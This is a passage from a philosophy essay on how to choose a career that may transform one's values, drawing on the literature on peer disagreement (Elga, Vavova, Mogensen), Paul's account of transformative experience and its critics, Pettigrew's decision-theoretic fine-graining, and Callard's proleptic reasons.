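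The obvious objection is that Beth also disputes Ann's views on souls and rights, so Ann isn't entitled to use them and should treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement. Elga replies that once Ann has set the cluster aside, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's moral judgement. She can't judge it by Beth's ability at mathematics, etiquette or film criticism either, because her opinion about which abilities go with good moral judgement is part of the outlook she has set aside.

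The woman has the same trouble with the banker she might become. Her effective altruism comes with related views, for instance that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's, and that well-off people need a good excuse for luxuries. The banker may reject these too. If she sets aside only effective altruism, she will mark the banker down for rejecting the related views, and will probably exclude the same people as before. If she sets aside the related views too, she may have no opinion left about the banker's judgement.

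Elga allows that if Ann and Beth agreed on much of politics and differed only on abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer, or nearly one.

### Ann, Beth and Clarisse

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Vavova (2014) illustrates how common ground shrinks as disagreement deepens by describing three people who disagree with you about abortion. She takes the names of the first two, Ann and Beth, from Elga. Ann shares your politics and agrees with you on every other moral matter. Beth is on the opposite side politically and disagrees with you about a great many moral matters. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about every moral matter.

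Most people would find Ann's disagreement the most troubling and Clarisse's the least. Vavova's explanation is that you have to assess each of them on grounds that the two of you don't dispute. With Ann you have plenty, and they suggest that her moral judgement is about as good as yours. With Clarisse you have set aside the whole of morality, so nothing suggests that she is a reliable judge of it. (Hilary Kornblith, whose discussion Vavova draws on, thought Elga had drawn the line in the wrong place. He thought that people like Ann and Beth share enough for their disagreement to trouble them both.)

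Vavova shows that you don't have to treat Clarisse as an equal just because you can't find fault with her on neutral grounds. Suppose all you know about two strangers is that they have radically different worldviews. You have no reason to be confident that they are equally likely to be right about anything, because ignorance about how two people compare isn't evidence that they are equal. Setting aside everything in dispute leaves you in much the same ignorance about how you compare with Clarisse.

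You still share many non-moral beliefs with Clarisse, though it is unclear how much they help you judge her moral reliability. Vavova finds it plausible that being sensible about ordinary facts is some sign of being sensible about morality. But she also finds it plausible that you need to share some moral beliefs with someone to judge their moral reliability, in which case agreeing that grass is green doesn't help. If shared moral beliefs are necessary, someone who sets aside all her values but keeps all her factual beliefs is hardly better able to judge than someone who sets aside everything.

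Partial bracketing therefore works best for small changes. If law school changed the woman's mind only about which charities do the most good, she would still have nearly everything she needs to assess her later self, but she would have very little if finance changed what she thought morality was about.

### What to do when there is nothing to go on

Vavova distinguishes two principles that tell you how to respond once you have assessed someone on independent grounds. Both are versions of Independence, the rule against using the reasoning in dispute to judge a dissenter. They differ in what the assessment has to show:

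- Under the No Independent Reason Principle, you must move towards the other person's view unless you find good reason to think that you are better informed or more likely to have reasoned well.
- Under the Good Independent Reason Principle, you must move towards the other person's view only if you find good reason to think that they are as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned well.

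The two principles are easier to remember as "strict" and "mild". They usually lead to the same conclusion when you know a lot about the other person, but when you have no basis for judging that person, only the strict principle requires you to revise your view.

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, makes the best case for the strict principle. He argues that real peers are rare. To be sure they had the same evidence about free will, two philosophers would have to read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spent thinking. But King doesn't find this reassuring, because in most disagreements it is unclear whose evidence or methods are better. If you have no reason to think that yours are, he asks, how can it be rational to go on believing what they support? He offers this as the principle a sceptic would need, and leaves open how often people lack such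 a reason.

Vavova answers with the example of Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything, moral and non-moral. You have no undisputed ground on which to defend your own reliability, so the strict principle would require you to revise practically every belief you have. Vavova objects that such a principle is no longer about disagreement. It requires you to answer the general sceptic, and it gives Zelda's dissent as much weight as Ann's. The mild principle doesn't require you to revise anything in response to Zelda, because you have no good reason to think she is reliable.

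This is persuasive against the strict principle as a rule for every case, but King is mostly concerned with people less strange than Zelda. You and a colleague may agree on a good deal, examine it, and find that it favours neither of you. King also asks only for *some* reason to think yourself better placed, and doesn't say that the reason must be independent of the dispute. If it can depend on the dispute, nearly everyone will have one, and his principle will seldom apply. Requiring an independent reason would turn his principle into the strict one, and Zelda is a problem for that.

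The mild principle doesn't require you to defer to Clarisse, but it doesn't establish that you may dismiss her either. Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no fact about how reliable you should think she is, there may be no fact about how confident you should be in your own view. Vavova replies that a rule about disagreement is only one part of rationality. Where that rule doesn't settle what to believe, other considerations do, and perhaps you may then take your own reasons at face value. She admits that this sounds like "epistemic narcissism".

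For the woman, taking her own reasons at face value would mean using the values she had bracketed. So if Vavova is right, bracketing may restrain her when she disagrees with someone fairly similar but have no effect when the other person is utterly different. That may be the correct result for beliefs, but it gives little help to anyone who hoped to use the wide approach to decide what to do about very unfamiliar values.

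### Applying the principles to a future self

The woman may have more independent evidence than usual, because the banker she is judging is the person she expects to become. The banker will be older, will know both ways of life from experience, and will probably remember her present arguments. The banker will also have a large salary to protect. Elga's rule allows the woman to take such facts into account. He imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80 percent confident beforehand that the friend would be the mistaken one in a disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident of it when such a disagreement happens. A large salary might affect moral judgement in a similar way, and the woman could look for evidence of this in disputes unrelated to charity.

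Both principles would let her keep her view if that evidence showed that the banker's judgement would be worse than hers, and both would require her to move towards the banker's view if it showed that the banker would be equally reliable. They differ when the evidence is too weak to show either. The mild principle then lets her keep her view, while the strict principle requires her to move towards the banker's. It also requires her to move towards the views of any other self she might become and can't assess, including some that contradict the banker's.

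Elga also applies his rule to past and future selves. After an ordinary change of mind, you and your other self still agree about most things, so each should give the other's opinion plenty of weight. After a religious conversion or a sudden loss of faith, the two selves agree about much less, and Elga thinks it may be inevitable that they don't trust each other. So the more an experience will transform you, the less weight you need to give now to the opinions you will have afterwards. This is a problem for the wide approach, because Sebo and Paul were asking about transformative experiences in particular.

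### Trusting other people's intuitions as you trust your own

Elga and Vavova both ask what reason you have to trust the other person. Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, points out that you never had such a reason for trusting yourself. When a moral verdict strikes you as true without any reasoning, you rely on that intuition without first checking that your intuitions are reliable. Mogensen argues that if you may do this for your own intuitions, you should do it for other people's too. Under his principle, Parity of Trust, knowing that someone else has a moral intuition gives you as much initial reason to believe its content as having it yourself would, other things being equal. When two people's intuitions conflict and neither has made a mistake that the other could point to, both should usually suspend judgement.

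Intuitions you had earlier, or will have later, deserve the same initial trust as the ones you are having now. Mogensen argues for this in answer to the objection that you can base a belief directly only on a present intuition, and that another person's intuition is just a fact you have heard about. In his example, your earlier self takes the place of the other person. Suppose you read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you turn it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, so turning the trolley will save them only if it hits someone on the loop and stops. Turning it seems permissible. After a break, you read the case again with equal care, and now turning the trolley seems wrong. It would be unreasonable to side with the second intuition merely because you are having it now.

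Someone could accept this and still give special trust to their own intuitions, past, present and future. Mogensen argues against this by adapting a case from Parfit. Surgeons will transplant half of your brain into another body, and the person who wakes up will have a certain moral intuition. You don't know whether the surgeons will also manage to transplant the other half into a different body. On one common theory of identity, you survive if only one transplant works but not if both do, since two people can't both be you. It would be bizarre if the success of the second operation decided whether the first person's intuition was evidence for you. Mogensen concludes that it can't matter whose intuition it is.

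He also doubts that common ground can help you judge who is reliable, as Vavova needs it to. Two people might agree about every moral question except consensual incest, which one finds permissible and the other finds wrong. Their agreement elsewhere doesn't help either of them predict who is right about incest, since they have the same record and one of them is mistaken. If that's correct, agreeing with Ann about everything else is weaker evidence about her reliability on abortion than it seemed.

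Under Parity of Trust, the woman would begin by trusting everyone's moral intuitions and then look for reasons to discount some of them, so she wouldn't need a standard that a value had to meet before she took it seriously. This seems to me the most promising answer to the evaluation problem so far, but it applies only to moral claims that strike people as true. A banker who simply wants a bigger house may have no intuition about what is right, so she couldn't use Parity of Trust to decide how much his wish should count. She also can't choose a career just by suspending judgement about morality.

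It is also unclear how many intuitions she could discount. Ralph Wedgwood, who rejects Parity of Trust, imagines learning that he will one day admire the police for being tough-minded enough to torture suspects. He thinks it would be rational to conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees, but offers a different explanation. Wedgwood knows a great deal about his present state of mind and can rule out obvious sources of bias, but he knows nothing about how he will come to approve of torture. His moral judgment must be wrong at one of the two times, and it is more likely to be wrong in the future.

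That explanation depends on his not knowing what his future self would be like. Suppose he learned that his future self would approve of torture despite being well rested, kind to his children, fully informed about torture and not brainwashed. Mogensen's argument would then give him reason to suspend judgement about torture. Many people would rather give up Parity of Trust than do that.

### Informed, coherent, stable and endorsed

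If the woman can't start from trust alone, she could look for standards that don't depend on anyone's particular values. Sebo and Paul use one when they write about people who seem "equally informed and rational". Four candidates are fairly common: a preference counts if it is informed, coherent with the person's other preferences, stable, or one the person would endorse on reflection.

Requiring people to be informed rules out preferences based on factual mistakes. If a man wants to work in finance because he thinks bankers go home at three, the woman learns little from his preference. But people also disagree about what counts as being informed. Vavova imagines someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant tapped a crystal ball with a toad's foot. To assess this person without begging the question, you would have to set aside your views about evidence too. Martin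 (2020) argues more generally, in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, that you can assess an opponent's capacity to know something only when the two of you don't dispute the conditions for knowing it. The woman may think that studies of poverty inform a career choice, while the banker thinks that only a few years of real work can.

Coherence seems less controversial. If someone prefers law to finance, finance to academia and academia to law, there is something wrong with the preferences whatever they are about. But it matters whether preferences must cohere at one time or over a whole life. Parfit invented a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. In one version, which Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the man's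 preferences change at midnight, and when Tuesday comes he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. As Sharon Street observed, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. Yet his preferences could be consistent with one another on Monday, and again on Tuesday. He would fail a test of coherence over time, but so would anyone whose values changed in a transformative experience, which is too much to rule out in advance.

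If you judged values by how stable they are, you would exclude a wish that someone has only when drunk. You would also favour a lifelong prejudice over the convictions of someone who gave up that prejudice last month.

Reflective endorsement is perhaps the most attractive of the four tests. It would discount an addict's craving if the addict wished to be rid of it, without any outsider having to decide that the drug was bad. But a person can reflect for years and still endorse something dreadful, and the same objection applies to the other three tests.

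Street's "ideally coherent Caligula" is an imaginary version of the cruel Roman emperor, with values that fit together perfectly. Suppose he wants above all to make other people suffer. He can know exactly what his victims feel, since that is what he enjoys. He can have wanted this all his life and, on reflection, be glad that he wants it. If the woman has only the four tests, she must count his preferences.

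She could say that nobody like him exists. Vavova makes a related point about belief, that disagreement is evidence of error only when someone actually disagrees with you. She also reports Street's comparison of such characters to an alien species, so unlike us that our intuitions about them may be worth little. This is a fair reason not to let an imaginary emperor weaken our confidence that cruelty is wrong. But the four tests have the same problem with real people. An ordinary slave-owner could have known how his slaves suffered, held consistent views about race, kept them until he died and thought them over carefully. Besides, rejecting Caligula's view of cruelty doesn't justify giving his wishes no weight. If preferences count simply because people have them, his have as good a claim as anyone's.

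The woman could instead add a test that excludes cruelty. That would keep Caligula out, but the test would rely on one of her own moral values, which he rejects. She can use it under partial bracketing, but not if she has set all her values aside.

Even the four original tests may express values. If you discount uninformed preferences, you think it matters whether people have the facts. Requiring reflective endorsement favours people who examine their lives over people who live by custom or obedience, and a devout person might see such examination as pride. Coherence is the most plausible exception, because anyone who asks what she has reason to do is already trying to avoid contradicting herself, so she arguably can't deliberate without some standard of consistency. But consistency alone excludes very few people and doesn't exclude Caligula.

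### Is the wide approach free of bias?

With full bracketing, Sebo and Paul's claim that the wide approach "will not lead to bias" is true but uninteresting. The woman could draw lots among whatever names she had, and the draw wouldn't favour any of them. But a thermometer that gave random readings could also be unbiased, if its errors averaged out, and it would still be useless for telling the temperature.

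If she brackets only some of her values, the claim may be false. Suppose she brackets effective altruism but keeps the assumptions of her class and her century. People who share those assumptions will then find it easier to have their values counted. She is most likely to keep the values that nobody around her disputes, because she is least likely to notice them.

She also has to decide whose disagreements determine which values she sets aside. Suppose she sets aside only the values that she and the banker disagree about, then judges everyone by the rest. She will judge the banker only by standards they both accept, but she will judge Caligula by her objection to cruelty, which he rejects. Suppose instead that she sets aside, for each person, whatever that person disputes. Then the banker has to meet many standards and Caligula almost none, so the more outrageous someone's values are, the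 fewer standards they have to meet. Neither procedure treats the two alike, and she would need a further value to choose between them.

A more modest version of Sebo and Paul's claim is defensible. If the woman sets aside her commitment to effective altruism, and enough of the views connected with it, she removes one known source of bias from her decision. Someone who tends to favour people from her old school can improve her hiring by covering that line of the application, even though her other prejudices will still affect how she reads the rest. Sebo and Paul expect many effective altruists to give weight to a wide range of preferences only "within certain limits". The woman would have to set those limits using values she had kept.

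## Can you know what a value is worth before you hold it?

Even if the woman keeps enough of her values to judge other people's, she still needs to know something about theirs, and she has never lived as a banker or cared about what a banker cares about. Paul argues that this kind of ignorance can make it impossible to put any value on a future life.

### The vampire's friends

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would give you new senses and immortal strength, and you would look fantastic in everything you wore. You would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern vampires get theirs from cows and chickens. Your friends were much like you before they all became vampires, and they love it. They say that life has a purpose it didn't have before, but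 that they can't really explain this to a human.

You can't compare a vampire's life with your own if you don't know what it is like to be a vampire. Paul thinks relying only on your friends' enthusiasm would also be suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences.

She believes that many ordinary decisions are like this, and her main example is having a first child. The argument goes roughly as follows:

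1. People usually decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like for them, so the value they are looking for depends largely on what it is like.
2. Nobody can know what it is like before doing it.
3. If you don't know what an outcome is like, you can't put a value on it with any accuracy.
4. To choose rationally in the standard way, you must put at least a rough value on each outcome.
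5. So nobody can rationally decide in this way whether to have a first child.

The conclusion applies equally to deciding not to have a child, since that requires the same comparison. Paul accepts that people have other reasons, such as wanting to pass on their DNA, but thinks the experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh them all.

Decision theorists have rules for people who can't assign probabilities. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under maximax, the one whose best outcome is best. In an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest, maximin might lead you to order the steak to avoid the risk of chewy seafood. Paul points out that these rules still require values. You know roughly how much you would dislike chewy seafood, but if you have never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, you have no value to use in either rule. She adds that labeling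 the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help, because you would need to know how delicious or how disgusting.

### Undefined, or only unknown?

Sebo and Paul state the conclusion more strongly. They say that your value function for such an outcome is "undefined", and that you are ignorant of its value, not merely uncertain. You can estimate a value you are uncertain about, but if the value is undefined, there is nothing to estimate.

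Pettigrew agrees that you may not know the value but doubts that Paul's examples show that there isn't one. If utility measures the intensity of your pleasure, the pleasure you would get from being a parent could be definite even if you couldn't find it out beforehand. Paul would have to rule out accounts of utility like this one before she could call the value undefined. She also concedes that a childless person might happen to guess close to the actual value, although it wouldn't be rational to rely on the guess, and a guess can be close only if the value exists or will exist.

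Perhaps the value will exist only later. If a person's values at any time cover only outcomes they can imagine at that time, the woman's present values may not cover how a banker's life feels from the inside, while the banker's values will give it a definite rating. She could try to predict that rating, but even if she succeeded, she would know how the banker will value the life without having a value of her own for it.

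The first step of the argument also applies poorly to an effective altruist, who chooses a career mainly for what it will do for others and counts her own experience only as one person's among billions. If she earns a fortune and spends it on malaria nets, the nets will protect children equally well whether or not she enjoys her work. It matters much more to her whether she would keep buying them.

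### Three things she might not know

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which experience you will have. Under a grey sky, you may not know whether you will walk home wet or dry, but you know what both are like. When a bat hunts an insect by echolocation, you may know which experience the bat is having but not what it is like.

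They argue that the vampire case is persuasive in large part because you don't know which experience you will have. Paul imagines that after you transform, you might find chicken blood revolting and crave human blood. The difficulty would then be that you can't predict your preferences, and decision theory is designed to handle unpredictable outcomes.

The evaluation problem adds the possibility that you have no standard. So the woman might lack any of these:

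- knowledge of what it is like to care about a beautiful house as much as the banker does;
- knowledge of whether she would come to care about it that much herself;
- a standard for deciding whether the banker's values are better or worse than hers, or deserve any weight at all.

A person can know what it is like to hold each of two sets of values and still not know which set to judge by. Someone who has left banking for charity work, for example, may remember exactly what her old values were like and be sure that they would return if she went back.

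### Similar experiences and better imaginations

Some philosophers deny that transformative experiences are as unfamiliar as Paul thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that you can get evidence about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or by watching a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting, or even raising a cat, is enough like parenthood to teach you something about it.

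Paul replies that looking after other people's children is a different kind of experience. You can learn to change a nappy on your nephew, but you won't learn what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise your own child, partly because you won't go through the same hormonal changes. She concedes more to Harman, accepting that someone who has practically brought up a sibling may already know what being a parent is like. But in that case, Paul says, the person's transformation happened earlier, and parenthood won't be transformative for them.

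This answer preserves the claim that nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it only by making the claim true by definition. It also leaves open how many people the argument applies to. For example, a childless woman with four younger brothers may be unable to tell whether it applies to her.

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, grants Paul more than Harman does. He assumes that you can't know what having a child is like, and that this unknown experience outweighs every other consideration. In that case, he argues, you need to know only whether the experience will be good or bad for you overall. You can often predict this from facts about the experience and about yourself. For instance, supertasters, who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, are much less likely to enjoy strong flavours, so a supertaster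 can expect to dislike Vegemite without having tried it. Sharadin thinks that people can also predict roughly how an experience will change them. For example, a selfish man who adopts a puppy may become less selfish, but he won't become completely selfless.

This works well enough if you are comparing something new with a neutral alternative. But the woman may expect both law and finance to be good, and she needs to know which would be better. Another question is whose values determine what is good. When an experience will change someone, Sharadin predicts how good it will be for the person she is likely to become. A life of buying houses would then count as good for the woman if she enjoyed it once she was a banker, even if it would appall her now.

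The Encyclopedia also describes the views of Amy Kind and Nomy Arpaly, who think the problem lies in our imaginations. Kind thinks a transformative experience is harder to imagine than a familiar one, but only by degrees. You can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good enough imagination could build up gradually from there to parenthood. Arpaly thinks we fail because important details don't occur to us. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold before it reached a giraffe's stomach. She thinks we also overrate our imaginations, as when a depressed person's family refuse to believe what they hear about depression because they can't imagine it.

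If Kind and Arpaly are right, the woman could learn a good deal about a banker's outlook by talking to bankers and believing what they tell her. She already knows what it is like to want money and to envy a colleague, and she can build on that experience. Kind and Arpaly's replies are least convincing about someone who has never been able to hear and is considering a cochlear implant, since that person has no similar experience to build on.

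In a meta-analysis, Mathony and Messerli found that people are no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones (cited in Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*). This makes it harder to argue that transformative experiences pose a special problem, although people might be bad at both kinds of prediction.

### Valuing an experience you can't imagine

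Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step of Paul's argument. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", in which customers have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and the thousands of people who have gone in have all said they greatly valued it. You have no idea what happens inside, but you have excellent evidence that you would value it too, so it would be rational to go in. In real life, people who have never been tortured know enough to refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars. You can also see that a dog tearing around a beach is happy without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

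They add that if Paul's argument worked, it would rule out far too many decisions. Any first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood. Expected utility theory requires you to put a value on that possibility too, so if you can't, you can't rationally accept the date. Almost any other decision also has some chance of leading to an experience you have never had.

People who have been through something usually disagree about it more than the Mystery Closet's customers do. Pettigrew has worked out a general method for using mixed reports. He calls it fine-graining, and first presented it in *Transformative experience and decision theory* as a "redescription strategy". The method adds your own utilities to the usual list of ways the world might turn out. You replace the single state "I become a parent", whose utility you don't know, with several states such as "I become a parent and value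 it at 3". You know the utility in each of these states because it is part of the description.

In his example, he is deciding whether to apply to adopt a child, and assumes for simplicity that he would succeed. He might value being a parent at −12, 3 or 10. Suppose that 30 percent of parents value it at −12, 60 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10, and that he uses these proportions as his own probabilities. Then:

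EU(apply) = 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If he values staying childless at 0, he shouldn't apply, even though 70 percent of parents value parenthood positively. He can reach this conclusion without knowing what parenthood is like.

The woman could do the same with finance. In the earlier invented figures, finance lost to law school by 37 to 50, because she saw a 70 percent chance of a drifted life that she valued at only 10. Suppose she now thinks the banker equally likely to rate that life at 80 or at 20. Her best prediction of that rating is 50. If she uses it instead of her own 10, finance scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 and wins. Fine-graining gives her a prediction of the banker's rating, but she still has to decide whether that rating belongs in the sum. (Pettigrew has a separate proposal for combining the ratings of different selves.)

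### Does relying on other people make the choice less yours?

Paul accepts that you could calculate in this way but thinks the choice would be inauthentic. When you choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, you remember both and imagine eating each one. The would-be parent who follows the statistics has no such connection with his own future. In Paul's view, he lets "Big Data" decide for him, much as someone might follow a moral code he had never made his own. Paul finds it bizarre that Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, might have one simply because she learns it would maximise her utility.

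Pettigrew answers that he consults other parents to find out about himself. Suppose a survey shows that 70 percent of parents value parenthood highly, and he adopts that figure as the probability that he would too. If he then learned that the respondents' values were drastically different from his in every other area of life, he would abandon the figure. Someone who merely followed the majority would have no reason to do that. Dougherty and colleagues similarly see nothing bizarre about Anne, who has changed her mind about what would satisfy her because she has new evidence. They think authenticity may require you to try to satisfy your own preferences, but doesn't restrict how you find out what would satisfy them.

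This is a good answer as long as your values stay the same. If working in finance would change the woman's values, the evidence she collects from bankers is about the preferences she would have later, which she may not regard as her own. She could reasonably feel alienated from a decision based on them, even if her predictions were accurate. But Sebo and Paul set alienation aside, because many effective altruists care more about doing the most good than about avoiding alienation. The woman might accept an inauthentic choice if it saved enough lives.

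### Which statistics apply to you?

Sarah Moss objects to fine-graining for a different reason. She thinks you can know probabilities, such as that a friend is 50 percent likely to be in Hamburg. She also thinks you should act on a probability only if you know it, and that you often can't get this knowledge from statistics about other people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the point with childbirth. Suppose 50 percent of women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that she has a 50 percent chance of a miraculous experience, because she may belong to a group with a much lower rate. Almost everyone belongs to many such groups. Moss thinks that when the stakes are high, you must be able to rule out belonging to a group with a different rate. People deciding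 whether to have a child usually can't do this.

Pettigrew agrees that you shouldn't just adopt the figure for all parents, but his reason is that you wouldn't be justified in doing so, whether or not probabilities can be known. If you know that you can't tell Craig from his identical twin Charlie, you aren't justified in believing that the man in front of you is Craig. Likewise, you aren't justified in adopting the overall figure if you know that you belong to a group for which it may be wrong.

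His solution is to include that doubt in the calculation. He describes himself as moderately anxious and suspects that anxious people find parenthood different, though he doesn't know how different. To add some numbers, suppose he thinks it equally likely that anxious parents are just like other parents, or that 50 percent of them value parenthood at −12, 40 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10. He should then average the two sets of figures, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

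EU(apply) = 0.4 × (−12) + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −2.3

He hasn't ruled anything out, but he has taken into account the possibilities he knows about, and he thinks this is enough for justification.

Moss could reply that he still lacks knowledge, since he may have overlooked some trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this asks too much. Hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain, so by that standard, when something important depended on the weather, hardly anyone could know that rain was at least 50 percent likely in the next ten minutes. A doctor whose treatment cured 98 percent of patients in trials couldn't act on that figure either, since her patient might belong to an unusual group. Pettigrew also doesn't accept knowledge as an ideal to aim for. He would be at least as happy with a justified belief that rain is 90 percent likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50 percent likely.

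He seems right that people can act reasonably without the kind of knowledge Moss requires. But his method is only as good as the evidence it uses. If the woman has no idea how people like her fare in finance, she can still assign probabilities, but she will be making them up.

### Trying out a life

Sebo and Paul are pessimistic about this evidence. They don't accept anecdotes as a substitute for the missing long-term studies, and they worry, much as Moss does, that she might not resemble the people in a study. Her own past seems more relevant. Perhaps she kept her commitments when she moved to a new city or changed her friends. But finance may differ from those situations in ways she can't yet see, and she may misremember how much they affected her.

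Sebo and Paul are right that none of this would make her certain, but Pettigrew's method doesn't require certainty. If she has kept her commitments through three big changes, she should think it somewhat more likely that she would keep them through a fourth. Pettigrew complains that Moss asks too much, and the same complaint could be made about Sebo and Paul's demand for evidence that rules out every relevant difference.

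She could also take classes in finance or spend a summer as an intern. Sebo and Paul, following John Stuart Mill, call these "experiments in living". They see a dilemma in such trials, because an informative one may already be changing her, but one that doesn't change her may not show her what the full life would be like.

The dilemma is most serious if she wants to know what it is like to have a banker's values, since she may have to acquire them to find out. She takes less risk in finding out which values she is likely to acquire. She could see how much her senior colleagues give away, and ask those who used to give more why they cut back. She could also watch for changes in herself. If she resents her monthly donation after ten weeks, that is some evidence of how ten years might change her.

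By then, the intern interpreting the evidence has preferences that have begun to shift. She may think that she is growing up and no longer feels guilty about everything. When she started in June, she might have called the same change corruption. She could have protected herself by writing down in advance which changes would be a reason to leave, but she may now think the list naive. Her earlier and later selves agree about what happened over the summer but disagree about whether it was an improvement, and a longer internship wouldn't settle that.

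### When everyone is glad afterwards

The same difficulty limits what you can learn from the Mystery Closet. The customers' reports are good evidence because the customers presumably came out with much the same values they went in with. Suppose instead that the closet makes people care only about having been inside it. Every customer would still come out delighted. You would know which values you were going to have and that you would be glad to have them, but you might still be right to stay outside.

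The vampires are in the same position as these customers. Their testimony is excellent evidence that you would enjoy being a vampire. But it supports becoming one only if a vampire's preferences ought to count, and you can't settle that by interviewing more vampires. Testimony and statistics can help the woman learn which values she will have, and similar experiences and a better imagination can give her some idea of what it is like to have them, but she has to get her standard for judging whether those values should count from somewhere else.

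Paul's own advice is to ask whether you want to discover who you would become. If you value the discovery for its own sake, you can choose the new life without predicting how good it will be. Pettigrew objects that singling out discovery is arbitrary, since you could just as well ignore everything except the beauty of the outcome. The advice would also be little help to the woman if law and finance would both transform her, because she would make a discovery either way.

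*Choosing to be changed* offers a standard that doesn't depend on knowing what the new life is like. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't imagine the work or how it would change her, but her commitments to being a doctor and helping people in need give her a strong reason to go. Similarly, you might miss a football match to sit with a grieving friend because that is what good friends do, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

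Julia is taking the narrow approach, since she judges the choice by her present values. Those values can justify her going to Syria, but she might come back believing she should have stayed with her family, and it would be circular to use them to show that this later belief was mistaken. She also already values the work she would do there. Someone who wants to learn to care about something that so far means little to her has no such commitment to rely on. Agnes Callard's proleptic reasons are meant for people in that position.

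## Can you have a reason to acquire a value you do not yet appreciate?

Julia could go to Syria for the sake of things she already cared about. The philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who try to care about something new, which she calls aspiration. Her main example in *Aspiration* (2018) is a student in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Jane wants to love classical music for its own sake, but she doesn't yet. She has to force herself to listen to symphonies, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer, and daydreams about entering a concert hall as someone who appreciates the music. Brad, in the same class, only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she would turn down any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music.

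### Why the obvious reasons don't fit

If someone asked Jane why she was listening to a symphony, she could say that she wants a good grade. But Brad could say that too, and it doesn't explain why she would refuse a good grade if she were still indifferent to music. She could say that music is valuable in itself, but she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. She can't give both reasons either. As Callard points out, it would be odd for someone who already loved music to take a class in how to appreciate it, even if she also wanted a good grade.

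Jane already likes music a little, but Callard argues that this liking doesn't explain why she works at wanting music more, because a desire explains only why you try to satisfy it. Her liking would explain why she plays an enjoyable song over dinner.

Under standard decision theory, her choice looks irrational. Hartman (2018), in a *Book Review* of *Aspiration*, points out that a psychology course might satisfy the student's current desires much better. She could appeal to the desires she will have after the music course, but she would need a reason to prefer those to the ones psychology would give her. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought big decisions such as emigrating or having a child all have this problem. As Callard (2017) explains in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Ullmann-Margalit held that the choice spans two personalities with different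 reasons, and that siding with either would be arbitrary.

Callard thinks that people like Jane are rational and that decision theory has missed something. Hartman reports one of her arguments, that when people typically break the norms we apply to an activity, we may have misunderstood which norms apply. That is a reason to look for another account, but it doesn't show that Jane is rational, since people also commonly play the lottery.

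### Reasons with two faces

In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) proposes a new kind of reason for people who know that they don't fully appreciate a value and want to improve. She calls these reasons "proleptic", which means roughly "anticipatory". A proleptic reason has two faces. The proximate face is whatever appeals to Jane now, such as the grade. The distal face is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Callard argues that this is a single reason, because neither face alone explains what Jane is doing, and treating them as two separate reasons that add up would describe someone other than Jane.

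In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, Callard describes a proleptic reason as a defective version of an ordinary one, held by someone who admits the defect. If you go to the shop for milk, you know what you are doing and why, but Jane knows only roughly, and she is embarrassed that she needs grades to motivate her.

Philosophers called internalists would prefer simply to add "wants to love music" to the list of things Jane wants now, because they think that what you have reason to do must be reachable by rational steps from your present desires. Callard replies that a list of Jane's desires at each moment leaves out the fact that she is on her way to wanting something else, just as a list of the places an arrow occupies at each instant leaves out the fact that it is moving. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that moving just means being in different places at different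 times.

### How aspiration differs from self-improvement

Callard used to be a vegetarian. While visiting relatives in Hungary, where nearly every dish contained meat, she decided she was being a bad guest. She started eating meat and even tried to enjoy it, because she thought a good guest would. Her tastes changed for the sake of hospitality, which she had valued all along. She calls this kind of change self-cultivation.

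Her decision to study classics was different. In her early twenties she entered a doctoral programme without being able to say what she would get from it, beyond "a fulfilling life". None of her existing values required it. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and gradually she began to see what was good about it. (She later became a philosopher instead.)

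The difference is in what you understand at the start. Someone who takes up jogging to have more energy already knows what is good about having energy. What Callard calls ambition is similar. An ambitious person who wants a million dollars believes she knows exactly what she will get out of it. By this definition, a wowho goes into finance purely to fund charities is ambitious. John Schwenkler, reviewing the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, adds the case of someone who takes a drug to stop craving cigarettes. That person changes his desires on purpose, but for the sake of something he already wanted.

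### Between having a value and lacking it

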